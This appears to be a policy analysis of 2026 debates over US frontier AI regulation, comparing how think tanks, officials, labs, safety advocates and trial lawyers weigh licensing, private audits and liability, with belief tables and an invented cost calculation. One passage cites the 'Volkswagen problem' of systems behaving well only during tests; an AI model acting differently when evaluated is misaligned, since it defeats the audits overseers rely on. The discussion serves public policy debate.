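Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wants Congress to act mainly to restrain other regulators. In testimony to one House subcommittee, he warned that European rules and state mandates were both putting pressure on American AI companies. Thierer (2025) told another House subcommittee in September that Congress should promptly write a clear national framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, campaigned in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected the ban. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute has argued for applying existing laws to harmful uses of AI before writing new ones.

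These skeptics disagree about private certification. The Reason Foundation gave the 2025 version of SB 813 qualified support because it was voluntary. Stout (2026), replying directly to Ball in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, is much less sympathetic. Stout thinks private verifiers would rearrange state oversight rather than replace it, because they need government licenses, access to secret systems and the power to withdraw certificates.

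Stout would focus on who can use the most dangerous abilities. A developer might have to check customers' identities, as banks do, before letting them use advanced hacking tools. Stout also wants defensive AI to spread widely and fears that a few licensed gatekeepers would slow that spread. In the hospital case, identity checks might have stopped the criminal, and better defenses might have protected the hospital. Neither would have done much about the July break-ins, which involved no customer.

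Government approval also has critics at the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI). In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argued in May that mandatory vetting would add little security and significantly harm innovation and competition.

### The Trump administration and its allies

David Sacks opposes an approval agency because of queues, China and the advantage it might give Anthropic. He also objects to concentrating power. Kahn quotes him as saying that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize."

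Yet in June Sacks had publicly given the government's reasons for forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Someone can support an emergency order and oppose a permanent agency, but this order heavily centralized control by leaving one department to decide who could use a leading model.

The administration doesn't have a single view. Hassett's idea of FDA-style approval and Bessent's FINRA plan both went further than Sacks would. A conservative commentary in the Washington Examiner supports only voluntary testing by CAISI, to give the government early warning, and rejects licensing.

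Republicans in Congress are divided too. Josh Hawley has co-sponsored bills on both liability and compulsory testing. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, attacks Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*. The group quotes Thierer criticizing the bill and prefers the White House's proposals.

### Safety advocates

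People who worry most about catastrophe agree that voluntary promises are not enough, and then divide.

Advocates of the strictest controls want developers to need government permission. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, describes how the United States could halt all training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and then set up a licensing system within about a year. The center-left think tank Third Way would let development continue but have a reviewer test each frontier model before release and block any that fail. Its paper *Check Before Launch* says either CAISI or private verifiers could do the reviews, as long as Congress pays for a stronger CAISI.

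Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would have the government examine developers first, because there isn't yet a healthy market of private auditors. Approved auditors could gradually take over. The group's August framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) adds that only the government should impose binding consequences. Ball would go in almost the reverse order, starting with private auditors and letting the government's eventual role become clearer with experience.

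Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI to build AVERI, shares Ball's preference for examining companies and not just models. He told Lawfare about the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests. An auditor who can inspect the company's records is more likely to notice that kind of deception than one who sees only a finished model. Bullock (2026) similarly looks for an approach between leaving developers alone and making them prove safety before they can proceed.

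Gabriel Weil would rely most on liability. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* says he argues that liability may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. But the compulsory insurance he proposes would also stop some releases, so he is closer to supporters of licensing than he first appears.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act exposed these divisions. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the draft the most serious AI safety bill yet but reported that the safety community was split over whether it was good enough.

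### Consumer groups and trial lawyers

The consumer groups and trial lawyers who opposed SB 813's liability shield put the right to sue first, though the consumer groups also wanted mandatory regulation. Public Citizen has since gone further by suing to halt frontier development.

Liability suits a family whose child died after talking to a chatbot, because the family knows which company to sue and the company can pay. An audit designed to prevent a biological attack might not cover that chatbot. People concerned mainly with such cases therefore have little reason to give up the right to sue in exchange for certification, even if they think the auditors are honest.

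### The companies and their trade associations

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit bill before it passed, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in the summer of 2026 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The companies differ over whether officials should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's June blueprint gave officials no such power, whereas Anthropic wanted them to have a limited one.

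Amodei goes further in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he proposes an agreement with China that would require tests before release and set a speed limit on using AI to automate AI development.

Trade associations are more cautious than these two members of the industry. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance all opposed versions of SB 813, even though no version required an audit. Many of the companies they represent use AI or build products on other companies' models. Such companies gain little from a reputation for frontier safety but might have to pay for audits if customers and courts come to expect them.

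### What each camp believes

The table simplifies, since hardly anyone in a camp agrees with every cell.

| Camp | Preferred tool | Are agencies competent? | The pacing problem | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-aware conservatives | Private auditors under government license | To license auditors, yes; to do the audits, doubtful | Keep detailed rules out of statutes | Serious |
| Free-market skeptics | Existing law and narrow rules on misuse | Rarely, and politicians may abuse them | Early rules will be wrong | Real but uncertain |
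| Sacks and allies | Voluntary testing at most | No, they create queues | Delay helps China | Secondary in their public case |
| Safety advocates for licensing | Government approval | Not yet, but money would help | Slow the technology if necessary | Very serious |
| Safety advocates for audits | Compulsory audits of companies | They need outside experts | Audit often | Very serious |
| Weil | Strict liability and insurance | They lack the developers' knowledge | Make developers pay for what rules miss | Very serious, but with likely warnings |
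| Consumer groups and trial lawyers | Lawsuits, with regulation for some | More trustworthy than private certifiers | Seldom discussed | Often less urgent than present injuries |
| OpenAI | Compulsory evaluation and audits | CAISI must grow first | Set a deadline for reviews | Serious |
| Anthropic | Audits and a limited power to block | Yes, with limits on discretion | Pace the frontier | Very serious |
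| Trade associations | Established industry standards | Doubtful | Conflicting state rules are a bigger worry | Seldom discussed |

### Changing one belief at a time

An invented calculation shows how much each belief matters. The earlier $200 million safeguard halves the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, but the $500 billion company has no financial reason to buy it. A licensing agency's review delays the release, at a cost of $100 million a month, whether or not the agency recognizes that the model needs the safeguard. The last two columns show how likely the agency must be to recognize the need before licensing is worth the delay.

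| Chance of catastrophe | Net benefit of the safeguard | One-month review | Four-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | None, since it costs more than the harm it avoids | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| 1 in 10,000 | $300 million | 33% | Never worth it |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4.8 billion | 2% | 8% |

Whether someone favors licensing depends mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe is. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, even a perfect licensing agency is not worth having, and ordinary liability can deal with smaller harms, but at 1 in 1,000 even a very poor agency is worth having. The agency's competence affects the choice only when the chance is between those two figures. This helps explain why Aguirre can favor licensing without thinking highly of today's agencies. It also suggests that a better CAISI would not by itself persuade someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely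 to support licensing.

A skeptic could fairly object that, besides wasting time, an incompetent agency might demand the wrong safeguard or block a model that hospitals need for defense. Including those harms would raise every percentage in the table.

With the risk fixed at 1 in 10,000, an agency that recognizes the need for the safeguard 40% of the time and can insist on it would secure it 40% of the time. So would an auditor that recognizes the need 80% of the time, if developers follow only half of its recommendations. Ball's argument about expertise is therefore not enough to choose between them, because the result also depends on what happens when a developer refuses. Making certification compulsory, as he now suggests Congress might, would help with refusals.

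Nearly everyone agrees that AI changes faster than the law, but this pacing problem explains less about people's preferences than all sides imply. Ball concludes from it that private bodies should write the details, Thierer that legislators should hold back, and Amodei that the technology may have to slow down. Sacks sees a four-month review as a drawback, while someone who thinks the extra months would let safety research catch up would see some of that delay as a benefit.

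Weil's position also depends on a fourth belief, that dangerous systems will usually cause smaller accidents first. Someone who shared Weil's view of tail risk but doubted this would need licensing or a fee charged in advance.

### Who moved in 2026?

Ball's change of position doesn't fit the table well. In December 2025 he already expected superintelligence, took biological weapons seriously and doubted that government could move quickly. By June he wanted a federal law, though his beliefs were much the same.

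The biggest change was in what doing nothing meant for the labs. In December it would have left them with little federal regulation, but by June they had to ask officials for approval under rules nobody could read. Ball compares the labs to cryptocurrency companies, which he says came to prefer clear regulation after the Biden administration's crackdown. He also complains that delays threaten the labs' finances, because they recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release.

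OpenAI had already moved away from licensing by 2025. In 2026 it moved back a little by endorsing the FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency power to suspend a model. OpenAI's own June blueprint had left that power out.

The administration's position changed the most. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), another AEI commentary, describes the shift from companies freely releasing their models to "an ad hoc licensing regime." Ball recalls that a draft executive order from late 2025 had dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion."

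Bullock's apparent change of mind is different because it reflects changes in the bill more than changes in his views. His main objection to the June draft was preemption, and the July bill preempted less.

### What these beliefs leave out

Almost every camp fears concentrated power, but they prefer different tools, partly depending on whether they fear the state or the labs more. Ball thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a few already powerful groups, including the federal government, can use frontier AI. Sacks fears an alliance between a regulator and Anthropic. Amodei says AI naturally concentrates economic power because models need so much computing power, and notes that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a way to restrain companies.

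Fear of a politicized licensing agency can outweigh a large tail risk. Suppose someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 also sees a 1% chance that whichever party governs will use the agency as a political weapon, and values that harm at $1 trillion. The expected loss from such misuse is $10 billion. Even a perfect agency would have to secure the safeguard for three such models to offset it.

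Some of this is distrust of the current administration. Ball wrote in June that nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience. In an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, he agreed that labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk was extraordinary. Thierer said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that taking down Anthropic seemed to have become the administration's first priority. A different president might ease such worries even if nobody's view of AI changed. But Americans for Responsible Innovation wants government examiners even though the same administration would appoint them, presumably because the group distrusts the companies more.

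People who agree about risk can still disagree about how to divide power between the states and the federal government. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter opposing the preemption in the June draft. Ball calls states useful laboratories in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, but wants their disclosure laws to become federal law. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That role in enforcement may satisfy state officials who want influence, but not those who think California should be free to write stricter rules.

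Interests also affect which tool people prefer, though they are a poor guide to whether an argument is right. Trial lawyers and Fathom both had a stake in the fight over SB 813. Fathom, where Ball has been a fellow, has since promoted the FRONTIER Act's forerunner in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

He supported private auditors well over a year before he took his new job, so the job can't explain that support. His views also didn't shift in the direction a simple financial motive would predict, since compulsory audits would put new duties on OpenAI. But OpenAI would also gain from predictable rules and quicker releases. Anthropic's motives are just as hard to judge from outside. A company that sincerely feared catastrophe would ask for strict rules on frontier developers, but so might one that expected to comply more easily than its rivals.
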